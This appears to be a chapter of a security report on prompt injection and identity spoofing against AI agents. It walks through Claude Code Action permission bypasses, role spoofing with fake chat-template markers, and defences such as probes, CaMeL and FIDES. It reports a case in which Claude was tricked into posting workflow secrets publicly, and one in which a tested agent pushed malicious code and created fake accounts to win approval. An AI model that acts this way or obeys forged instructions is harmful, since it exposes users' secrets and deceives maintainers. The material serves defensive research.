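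Manifold argues that a human reviewer might question an unusual change, while the same false credentials can fool an AI model consistently. As SC Media describes it, the demonstration didn't include human reviewers. The concern about consistency is still reasonable, because an attacker who finds one project with such a rule can try the same name on every other project with that rule.

SC Media notes that the weakness isn't in Git, so updating Git won't fix it, and each project has to change its own rule. Checking which account opened the pull request would have stopped this forgery, as long as the software compared account IDs and not display names. But a famous developer may have no role in the project, and someone could steal their account. Write access, meaning permission to change the project's code, is a better guide than fame to whom the project trusts, and GitHub already records which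 accounts have it.

Maintainers understandably want such shortcuts because popular projects receive more proposed changes than a few volunteers can comfortably review. They make exceptions for automated accounts for the same reason.

### When Dependabot only seems to be the author

Dependabot is a GitHub bot that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. Its pull requests are frequent and mostly routine, so some projects merge them automatically. They do this with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts, called workflows, when something happens on GitHub.

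To recognise Dependabot, workflows often check whether the `github.actor` field contains the bot's name. GitHub fills in this field, so an attacker can't simply type a false name there. But Synacktiv's *GitHub Actions exploitation* explains that the field refers to the last identity to act on the pull request, which may not be the one that opened it. One workflow that Synacktiv examined relied on this check before merging code.

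An outsider can exploit the difference by getting Dependabot to act on a pull request that contains the outsider's code. The workflow then finds Dependabot's name in the field and applies the exception. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* calls this a confused deputy attack and warns that it can also bypass bot exceptions in AI workflows. Wiz's quick search found several popular projects that let Dependabot start Claude Code Action.

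GitHub's field is accurate, but it doesn't show what these workflows use it to check. Each project writes its own condition, so each has to be fixed separately. The tool zizmor, which checks workflows for security mistakes, flags conditions of this kind. A safer workflow would check which account opened the pull request and whether anyone else had added commits since.

### How any GitHub App passed the write-permission check

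Claude Code Action had a broader exception for bots. Projects use it to review code, sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests) and write changes. By default, it can read and modify the project's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anybody can open an issue in a public project, so Anthropic allowed only users with write access to start the agent.

RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, describes how the check worked. RyotaK is a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security company. In simplified form, the rule was:

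```
if the account's name ends in "[bot]":   allow
otherwise:   allow if the account has write or admin access
```

Names ending in "[bot]" belong to GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub under their own identity. The exception seems to have rested on the idea that a project's administrators choose which Apps to install. But anyone can create an App, and an App can open issues in any public project, including projects that never installed it. An attacker could therefore get past the check as follows:

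1. The attacker creates a GitHub App and installs it on a project of their own.
2. The App opens an issue in the target project, with instructions for Claude in the text.
3. The check finds "[bot]" at the end of the App's name and lets the run start.
4. Claude reads the issue.

GitHub correctly reported that an App had opened the issue, so the attacker didn't need to spoof anything. The mistake was to assume that the project trusted the account just because it was an App.

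The software has two modes. In tag mode, Claude responds when somebody mentions it. In agent mode, Claude carries out a task the project wrote in advance, such as sorting each new issue. Tag mode already had a further check that rejected Apps, but agent mode did not.

### From one issue to every project using the software

RyotaK examined a workflow in which Anthropic used Claude to sort issues for one of its projects. He wrote an issue that looked like an error message, so that Claude would respond as if it had failed to read the text and follow the supposed instructions for trying again. Claude read the secrets in the workflow's memory and copied them into the public issue.

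Those secrets included credentials for obtaining a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the running workflow and its project. Anthropic's server accepts this statement as proof of identity and returns a token with write access to that project. An attacker who had copied the credentials could make the same exchange. Anthropic's server would correctly verify GitHub's signature but give the token to the attacker instead of the workflow.

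Claude Code Action's own repository ran a similar workflow. An attacker could have used it to put malicious code into the action, and from there into every project that used the action. RyotaK's article includes a picture of a test commit he made by exploiting the flaw. He doesn't report that anyone else exploited this flaw before the fix.

RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the missing check to agent mode. By default, apps can no longer start the agent. Anthropic also addressed the related problems he reported, and RyotaK says all of them were fixed by version 1.0.94. The company rated them 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid him $4,800.

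Projects can still make exceptions for bots with the "allowed_bots" setting. Anthropic's *Security* page warns that the software doesn't check whether an allowed bot has write access, or even whether the project has installed it. A public project that allows all bots can therefore be open to the same attack. The page recommends listing particular Apps, although Wiz's Dependabot example shows that an outsider may be able to use a listed bot too.

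Anthropic added a check called "checkHumanActor", but it tests only whether the GitHub account is of the type "User". A program can operate an account of that type, and one person can operate several, so an authenticated account need not represent an independent person. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent that the institute was testing proposed malicious code to a real GitHub project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve the code.

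### Letting everyone in

While studying the bot exception, RyotaK noticed that some projects had turned off the write-permission check altogether. The setting "allowed_non_write_users" lets a project list users without write access who may start the agent, or allow anyone to start it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that this was risky and advised using it only for workflows that could do very little, such as label issues. But Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues allowed anyone to start the agent, and many projects copied it.

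The setting exists because an agent that sorts bug reports is of little use to a public project if it ignores reports from the public. RyotaK objects that even the recommended limits left too much exposed. On GitHub, permission to label issues also includes permission to edit and delete them. The workflow needs a paid Anthropic key, which an attacker could steal. The software also published a summary of each run, where Claude could reveal secrets to anyone who looked.

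Anthropic has since turned the summary off by default, restricted one of the commands that could send data out, and begun removing secrets from the programs that Claude starts. According to its *Security* page, this last step reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. RyotaK still advises against the setting. He had reported around 50 other ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. On 17 February 2026, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, another coding agent.

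The permission to edit issues also undermined the check on who started a run. An attacker could trick the issue-sorting agent into revealing its GitHub token, wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking Claude for help, and use the token to rewrite that issue before Claude read it. Claude would then read the attacker's text in an issue that a trusted person had opened.

### Changes after the maintainer's approval

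This attack works because an agent starts reading some time after someone authorises it. Suppose Pike labels an issue "claude", and Northmill's workflow treats this as an instruction to fix the problem. GitHub has to start a machine before the software can fetch the issue and its comments, and in that time other people can add comments that Pike hasn't seen.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem. Version 1.0.3 of the software introduced a time filter for comments in tag mode, according to a release note on NewReleases. If T is the moment when Pike authorised the run, the filter applies this rule:

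> Include a comment only if its author wrote it, and last edited it, no later than T.

According to the developers' note in *Claude Code Action*, the software's repository, the filter should stop people from planting instructions by editing comments after the trigger. Titles needed similar protection, so in version 1.0.29, listed in Anthropic's *Releases*, the software began taking the title from GitHub's original notice of the event instead of fetching it later. After RyotaK's report, Anthropic also made the software ignore issues edited after the trigger.

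All these protections depend on the correct value of T, and *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* (Jha) describes a way to change it. The attacker is a collaborator with GitHub's "triage" role, which projects give to people who help sort issues. The role lets them comment and manage labels, but not change code or start Claude.

When someone applied a label, the software looked up the time in the issue's history. It searched for events in which anyone had applied a label with the right name, and took the newest. In Pike's case, a triage collaborator could exploit this as follows:

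1. At 10:01, Pike applies the "claude" label. The software checks her write access and starts a run.
2. At 10:02, the collaborator posts a comment.
3. At 10:03, the collaborator removes the label and applies it again.
4. Pike's run looks up the newest labelling and sets T to 10:03. The comment from 10:02 now counts as something that was there when she gave her approval.

The software would not start a run if the collaborator did the labelling, but the collaborator doesn't need a run of their own, because Pike's already has permission to edit files, commit the result and push it to GitHub.

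Jha's company, CodeAnt AI, tested version 1.0.185 with simulated responses from GitHub. In the test, the maintainer had asked Claude to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The attacker's comment supplied a false value and contained no instruction to the model. The outcome depended on who applied which label:

| What happened | Value of T | Comment included? | Result |
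|---|---|---|---|
| The collaborator tried to start the agent directly | None | No | Run refused |
| Only the maintainer applied the label | 10:01 | No | No file |
| The collaborator later applied a different label | 10:01 | No | No file |
| The collaborator later reapplied the same label | 10:03 | Yes | File committed and pushed |

When the testers changed the software to require that the same person had caused both events, T went back to 10:01 and the attack failed, which is good evidence that the lookup caused the problem. The tests used a local stand-in for the model, so they show what the software would give Claude and let it do, but not how reliably Claude would use the false value. A model that looks for suspicious commands would have little to notice, since the maintainer had asked it to copy a value from the discussion.

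The attack is also hard to carry out. The project must use a label to start a run that can write to the project, the attacker must already be a collaborator, and the relabelling must happen before the run looks up the time. The planted comment must also be relevant to the maintainer's task. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, which is high but not critical.

CodeAnt AI reported the flaw on 5 August 2026, and Anthropic validated it on 13 August. As of 24 August, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fixed version. Until it does so, Jha advises projects to stop people without write access from applying the trigger label, or to start Claude without having to look up the time afterwards.

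As a lasting fix, Jha recommends that the software carry the identity of the original event through the whole run. Requiring the same person would stop the triage collaborator, but if Pike had applied the label twice, the software still couldn't identify which of the two events authorised the run. The software should stop whenever the authorising event can't be identified.

Projects can also limit the damage from a bad run. By default, when someone mentions Claude, the software puts its changes on a new branch, separate from the main code, and leaves a person to open the pull request. Pike could then notice the false value before merging it, unless Northmill's other systems automatically built or released software from the new branch.

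## Text that imitates the user inside the model's context

Claude Code Action's filters control which comments reach Claude. Comments that pass are added to the model's input along with the maintainer's request, and the software labels each part of that input with a role: system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. In role spoofing, an attacker places text in one role, usually a tool result, that the model treats as coming from another, usually the user. The attacker only needs a way to put text in something the agent will read, not access to Joan Pike's GitHub account or Ruth Hale's email address.

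### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. In its October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Parts of the Model Spec that nobody can override |
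| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message |
| Developer | The company building a product on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text |

An email that the accounts assistant fetches arrives as a tool result, so under these rules it has no authority, even if Hale really wrote it. Text in quotation marks or in a data format such as JSON also has no authority, even inside the user's own message. The model should treat any instructions in such text as information.

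A user or developer can still give quoted text some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer quotes a customer's preferences and tells the model to follow them only on matters of style. In the quotation, the customer asks for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount they want. The model should add the line and refuse the discount.

Delegation can also be implicit. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version clarified that a model may follow relevant tool results when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. The model should consider how much control the user probably has over the file, so a project's own file deserves more trust than a random web page. This exception is based on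 authorship, and the model has to judge the evidence for it.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, describes a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it, and so could an attacker who passes for the user. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference.

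Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies that deploy Claude) and users. Claude should generally, but not strictly, trust them in that order. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but decide what to do based on what its principals want.

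Both companies present these documents as goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

### Claims that ask for more caution

Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it. A user who writes "I'm the developer" therefore still has only a user's authority. Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

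Suppose an employee's message to Northmill's assistant contains a line that claims to come from the company's administrators. If the line gives the employee permission to see everyone's salaries, the assistant needs to know who wrote it. If the line tells the assistant not to discuss salaries with this employee, the assistant can simply comply, because the employee could have asked for that anyway. The general rule is:

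> Follow an unverified request only if you would follow it from the least trusted person who could have written it.

Under this rule, a forger gains nothing by using a false name, because the agent would have done the same thing if they had used their own. A mistake about the author also does no harm, so the agent doesn't have to investigate every claim of authorship.

OpenAI's rules have a similar effect, because users can already ask the model to be more careful. OpenAI tells the model to lean towards asking the user before doing anything that could cause harm when it is unclear where an instruction came from. In one example, a user pastes an article that ends with a request to search their email for a social security number and send it to a stranger. The model should summarise the article and ask whether the user wants it to find and send the number.

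Requests to stop or ignore something can sound cautious and still do harm. The researcher who posed as Andy asked Andy's agents to ignore a "fake Andy", which would have locked out their real owner. Someone could also email the accounts assistant and ask it to suspend all payments to Kestrel Tools because of suspected fraud. The assistant should refuse unless it would do this for a stranger, since a stranger could have written the email. The developer should therefore judge such requests by their consequences.

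The rule also depends on knowing which role the text is in. The least trusted possible author of a line is normally the user if the line is in the user's message, but anyone on the internet if it is in an email. A model that confuses the two roles can follow the written policy and still obey a stranger. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists claims of authority and prompt injections among the questions the constitution has to deal with.

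### How a chat template marks roles

Before a model reads a conversation, software formats the messages with a chat template. The template writes each message as an opening marker, a word for the role, the text and a closing marker. The markers are special tokens, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary, and only the template can insert them.

People also write these markers as ordinary characters, for example in documentation, so an attacker can type the same characters in an email. The software then splits them into several ordinary tokens. The text may look like a marker to a person, but the model receives different numbers than it would for a real one.

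The markers are therefore better evidence than most of the identity signals that agents rely on. Anyone can type a From line or a display name, but an outsider can't produce a real marker if the software works properly. A model could find the true role of any text in two steps:

1. Look back to the most recent real opening marker.
2. Read the role that follows it.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) can do this with only two layers. The proof holds for every conversation up to a chosen length, including those that contain fake markers.

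The application assigns each message's role, so the role doesn't establish who wrote the text. OpenAI describes the user role partly as a "catch-all" for data that someone wants to give the model. If a developer pastes incoming email into the user's message, the model can identify the role correctly and still attribute a stranger's words to the user.

### Text that sounds like someone else

Models often don't use a text's label, the reliable way to identify its source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models perceive the source of a text from how it sounds. On this account, an instruction on a web page works as a prompt injection because it sounds like something a user would write, even though it is labeled as a tool result.

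Many models write out their reasoning in a recognisable style before they answer. Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning in that style into user prompts and tool results. The models treated it as their own thinking, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with close to zero without the forged reasoning.

Ye and colleagues also measured the confusion inside the models. A model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token it reads. They built "role probes", simple classifiers that use these activations to estimate which role the model attributes the text to. Injected text produced activations like those of the role it imitated. The degree of confusion, measured before the model had written anything, predicted whether an attack would succeed. This makes it less likely that the models recognised the forgery and complied for some other reason.

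Edelman and colleagues agree that style matters, but they found that models also respond to imitated structure. To separate the two effects, they gave models a finished conversation, picked out a few words and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. In one version, they ran the text of several messages together inside a single message, so the style suggested the wrong role but no markers supported it. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, so the style gave no clue to the role, and added fake markers.

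Misleading style alone hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did, whereas GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style than with fake markers alone. The exact pattern is uncertain because the models' answers also depended on how the researchers worded the question. For each model, the researchers reported the most effective of several kinds of fake marker, so the results show what a well-prepared attacker could do.

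### How often a forged user succeeded

An attacker can use both cues at once, by writing a request that sounds like the user and surrounding it with fake markers. Edelman and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplaces for testing agents against prompt injection. They picked more than 100 random pairs of tasks for each model, with one task from the user and one from the attacker, and ran each pair in two ways:

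- In the control runs, the user asked for the first task and then, once the agent had finished, for the attacker's task as well.
- In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task. The attacker's task was in a tool result, in text that imitated a new message from the user.

The forged text appeared to close the tool result, continue with a reply from the model and then open a message from the user. The real marker that closes the tool result would still come after the forged text, so the forged text ended with an imitation tool result for that marker to close. SMTP smuggling similarly uses a false end mark to make a mail server read one email as two.

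| Model | Did the task when injected | Did the task when the user asked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The ratio is the injection rate divided by the control rate. Some of AgentDojo's attack tasks are obviously malicious, such as sending someone a Facebook security code and then deleting the evidence. A model may refuse such a task from anyone, so a failed attack doesn't necessarily mean that it detected the forgery. The division adjusts for this. A ratio near 100% means that the model carried out forged requests about as often as real ones. Claude Opus 5's 103.6% is within the margin of error of 100%, so it is not evidence that the model followed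 forged requests more readily than real ones.

The ratio measures how well the impersonation worked. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs the injection rate, which was 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, because refusing a harmful task protects the user even when the model is wrong about who wrote the task.

To limit the role of refusals, Edelman and colleagues also built a test with 24 short tasks involving bank accounts, email, documents, calendars and heating controls. Any task could serve as the user's request or the attacker's, and every correct answer required a specific action, so the researchers could tell which request the agent had followed.

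The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. It succeeded 98.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's resistance did not carry over to AgentDojo, where its ratio was among the highest.

About a third of the test cases involved security-sensitive tasks, such as sending the total of an invoice to an outside account. This result matters most for the accounts assistant, because a forged change of bank details looks like its usual work and the model has little other reason to refuse.

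### What the attacker was allowed to do

These tests gave the attacker more freedom than some real systems would. The attacker could put any text into a tool result, and the software passed it on unchanged. By default, AgentDojo converts tool results into YAML. This data format represents some characters and line breaks differently, which can spoil an imitation of the template.

Edelman and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test under stricter conditions for two models. With the default YAML format, GPT-5.4 followed injected requests 86.6% as often as real ones, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. When they switched to JSON and altered the line breaks and quotation marks in the attacker's text as JSON requires, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. The format can therefore affect whether the attack works, but developers can't rely on it for protection.

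The study also didn't include the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by 24 November its *Changelog* was recommending the GPT-6.2 family to developers. Both are newer than GPT-5.4 and may resist these attacks better. OpenAI reports that training models to rank conflicting instructions by trust made them more robust to injections in tool results. The company's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for successful attacks so that OpenAI can train its models against them.

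OpenAI also says there that its latest models score near the maximum on common robustness tests. This is consistent with Edelman and colleagues' results, because a model can learn to resist the attacks it was trained on and remain vulnerable to others.

### Why training against one cue can leave the other

To study how this could happen, Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer model on conversations made of meaningless tokens. User messages and tool results used the same tokens but in different proportions, which served as their "style". The model had to reply one way to a user and another way to a tool result, so its reply revealed which role it had inferred. The training had three stages:

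1. In 90% of the first conversations, nothing separated the messages. The other 10% used role names and markers made from ordinary tokens, much as transcripts in a real model's training data might.
2. The model then learned from conversations with real markers.
3. In the last stage, half of the conversations included a message in the wrong style for its role. The example replies followed the true role, so the model learned to ignore the style.

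After the second stage, imitated style fooled the model, but fake markers alone did not. After the third, the reverse was true. An attack that combined the two worked after both stages, though slightly less often after the third.

The results fit a model that changed from the first rule in this table to the second:

| How the model finds the role | Imitated style | Fake markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
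| From the style | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| From the latest marker, real or fake | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| From the latest real marker | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The third rule is the reliable one, but nothing in the last two stages favoured it over the second. Those stages contained no fake markers, so both rules gave the same answers and the model could score perfectly with either. The two-layer network in Edelman and colleagues' proof shows this precisely. A setting, η, controls how much a fake marker counts, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (as much as a real one). The network always finds the true role at η = 0 but follows forged roles at η = 1. Every value of η gives identical results on conversations without fake markers, so the model cannot learn which value to use from such conversations.

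Edelman and colleagues then checked the idea on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained one copy to resist imitated style and another to resist fake markers, and asked each where parts of a conversation came from. All the attacks were new to the models:

| Attack | Original model | Trained on imitated style | Trained on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
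| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other fake markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

*Figures are the share of correct answers.*

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on but remained almost as vulnerable to the other kind as before. The test measured answers to a question about authorship, and the results may not carry over exactly to what an agent does with its tools.

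Edelman and colleagues accept that developers might solve the problem by training models on such attacks, but they consider this solution brittle because a new kind of forgery could still work. The last column is somewhat encouraging, since a model trained on four kinds of fake marker also resisted seven others. The natural next step would be to train on both cues at once.

### Detecting the confusion

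The software that runs a model applies the template, so it always has a record of each message's true role. If it could also measure the role that the model assigns to each message, it could stop whenever the two differed.

Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of an earlier message to the model and asking whether the user had sent it. Both models they tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, attributed forged text to the user every time and never misattributed a clean tool result. This method is slow because it requires extra questions about each part of a message. An attacker can also defeat it by adding a sentence that tells the model to answer that everything came from a tool. With that sentence added, the method detected none of the attacks on Gemma and 25% of those on Qwen.

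Their second method reads the model's activations instead of its answers, building on Ye and colleagues' role probes:

1. The researchers generated conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens. The style carried no information, so the probe had to learn how the model represents structure.
2. They trained the probe to estimate, for each token, whether the model was treating it as part of a tool result.
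3. When a real tool result arrives, the probe scores every token in it. If any token looks strongly enough like text from elsewhere, the software flags the whole result. An attacker therefore can't hide a forgery by adding harmless text around it.

The probe detected more than 99% of the attacks on each model without flagging any clean conversation. It also caught every attack that included the sentence about tools. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages and left open whether the probes could serve as detectors. Edelman and colleagues tried more than 100 variants of that approach for each model, and even the best performed worse than the probe, as did classifiers they trained directly on examples of injections.

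The 99% figure covers only attacks that fooled the model at least once in eight attempts. That is a sensible choice for a detector of confusion, but it excludes nearly half of the attacks on Gemma in the researchers' own test. A detector that wrongly flags about one conversation in 700 could plausibly have flagged none of the 2,156 clean conversations. For an agent that reads thousands of emails a day, that error rate could mean several false alarms daily.

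The researchers also used a fixed set of attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant did well on a fixed set too, until an attacker could revise its emails after each failure. Installing the probe also requires access to the model's activations, which the company running the model has but a developer using GPT-5.4 over the internet does not.

The probe can't detect injections that don't involve role spoofing, either. If an email signed "Ruth Hale" asks for new bank details, the model may correctly treat the whole email as a tool result and still be wrong about who wrote it.

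### Keeping the label attached

Research on role confusion has continued through 2026. Edelman and colleagues cite Zhan and colleagues, who tested fake markers on four families of open models and found them less effective than real ones. Edelman and colleagues respond that a properly constructed attack still works on current models. They also cite Laddha and colleagues, who likewise found that different models follow different cues, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who could predict from the activations of two smaller models whether the models would follow the instruction hierarchy.

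Other researchers want to change how models receive roles. In a standard template, the role appears once, at the start of a message, and the model has to keep track of it through text that an attacker may have written. Wu and colleagues, and separately Panickssery and Ackerman, proposed adding a role signal to every token. Su and colleagues instead gave each role its own stream of text. According to Edelman and colleagues, these designs improved resistance to prompt injection, but their developers did not test them against fake markers.

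The same weakness can undo a developer's checks on email. Suppose Northmill's software examines a forged message from "Ruth Hale", finds that it failed DMARC and puts "sender not verified" at the top of the tool result. The forger has anticipated this, and halfway down, the email imitates the end of the tool result and the start of a new user message asking for the change of bank details. A model that follows the fake markers will apply the warning only to the first half and treat the request as the user's own. The correct label therefore protects Northmill only if the model applies it to the whole email.

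## Designs that do not rely on the claimed author

A developer can design an agent on the assumption that the forger has already succeeded. They treat everything in an incoming email that points to its author as false, including the From line, the quoted approval and any text that imitates the user, and work out what the attacker could still make the agent do. Under Northmill's original rule, the attacker could make the accounts assistant change Kestrel Tools' bank details, and then collect Kestrel's next payment.

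### Sender details supplied by the software

In a trusted metadata envelope, the software that receives a message records who sent it, separately from the message's text. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an envelope designed for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. It holds the sender's identity, the channel, the time and some routing information. The model has instructions to identify senders only from the envelope. The software also marks display names, quoted messages and tool results as untrusted.

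Maiti presents this as the way to stop attacks like the one in which a false "Chris" took over Ash. But Ash probably had the impostor's real user ID at the time, so giving the model the sender's correct identity may not be enough.

It is unclear how much of this was running. Maiti writes that all nine agents received five written rules, such as not treating quoted text as commands. A table of the project's stages lists only these rules for the March 2026 version and includes the full framework in a planned move to new infrastructure. The results from the 90-day deployment mostly concern stored passwords and file permissions. An audit found four serious problems, including 12 credentials exposed in one agent's start-up file, and the company fixed them the same day. Maiti says labelling untrusted content made agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but gives no figures and reports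 no test of spoofing.

Maiti calls this layer the "most brittle" of four because it depends on the model following instructions. The other three isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, keep passwords from it and block connections to unapproved addresses. They would still work if a forger fooled the model, but they wouldn't protect Kestrel's payments. The accounts system would be an approved address, and the component that holds the passwords would add Northmill's password to a forged request just as it does to a genuine one.

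Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, measured how much a source label helps. An attacking agent asked another agent to install a tool that would steal a file. In some runs, the receiving software added a strong label, which correctly identified the message as coming from another agent and marked it untrusted. In others, the attacker also added one line claiming that the user had delivered the message directly. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse completely:

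| Agent software | No label | Strong label | Strong label and forged line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | | 34% | 52% |

*Each figure covers 100 runs, divided among five Chinese models. A blank means that no figure is given here.*

The label helped a lot when the attacker didn't contradict it. With the forged line, the model had the label's true statement and the attacker's false one about the same message, and in Claude Code and Hermes it followed the false one much more often than before. The small drop for OpenClaw could be chance. Other safeguards later stopped some of these attacks, so the figures don't show how often the attacker got the file. Han measured the unlabelled runs on other days, so the label's exact benefit is uncertain.

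The agent's memory could matter even more than the label. In 20 runs of Claude Code with a DeepSeek model and a strong label, the failure rate was 10%. It rose to 80% when the agent's memory included successfully completing a similar task. An agent that has accepted one forged request might be more likely to accept the next.

Northmill could have ordinary code read the envelope and withhold the tool for changing bank details unless the request came from Hale's account. This restriction would hold even if the model ignored the label, but it would be only as reliable as the evidence in the envelope. A chat platform's stable ID is stronger evidence than an email address.

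### Planning before reading the mail

Labels can fail because the same model reads the attacker's text and chooses the action. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing these jobs between two models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, combines this idea with checks on where data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, and writes a short program to carry it out.
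2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy function checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a clerk at Northmill signs in and asks the assistant to match the day's invoices to orders. The program might be:

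```
for email in read_inbox(today):
    invoice = quarantined_model("Extract the invoice", email)
    match_to_order(invoice)
```

An email forged in Hale's name can't change any bank details here, because the program contains no step that changes them. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false invoice number or amount, and only a policy can limit how those values are used.

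According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on teams of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents with a coordinator above them, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers caution that stronger attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might have succeeded. They also ran CaMeL with no policies, so their results test only the separation of the plan from the data.

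All the attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a coordinator summarised a database of job applicants that contained an attacker's instruction, then put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent used CaMeL. A summary containing "Ruth Hale wants new bank details" could cross between Northmill's agents in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, puts instructions and data in separate fields, and its interpreter keeps tool results out of the instructions. With multi-CaMeL, none of the attacks succeeded.

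A program written in advance can still contain an authorship-based exception. If the clerk asks the assistant to update bank details whenever the finance director has approved the change, the privileged model might write:

```
if quarantined_model("Did Ruth Hale approve this?", email) == "yes":
    change_bank_details(supplier, new_account)
```

A forged approval makes the condition true, so the attacker selects a step that the clerk has already authorised, without adding one to the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can make the agent follow a dangerous branch of its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) classifies branch steering as a failure to control data, since every action the agent takes is in the authorised plan.

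A policy could refuse the new account number because it came from an email. The software can also treat the whole step as untrusted because an email determines whether it runs, as the system *SPA* (2026) does. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies of this kind.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES also separates trusted from untrusted data, but its agent can plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can list who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels:

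> Integrity: trusted only if every source is trusted.
> Readers: only the people allowed to read every source.

In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One from Priya contains early sales figures, and in another, Marco asks about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, because only Alex could read both. The software therefore stops the agent from sending Marco the figures on its own.

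FIDES stores untrusted text in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or ask a quarantined model to extract information from the text. If the planning model reads the text itself, the software treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, which leaves out cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. When FIDES hid the text but did not run its policy check before each action, 21 succeeded. With the checks on, none did.

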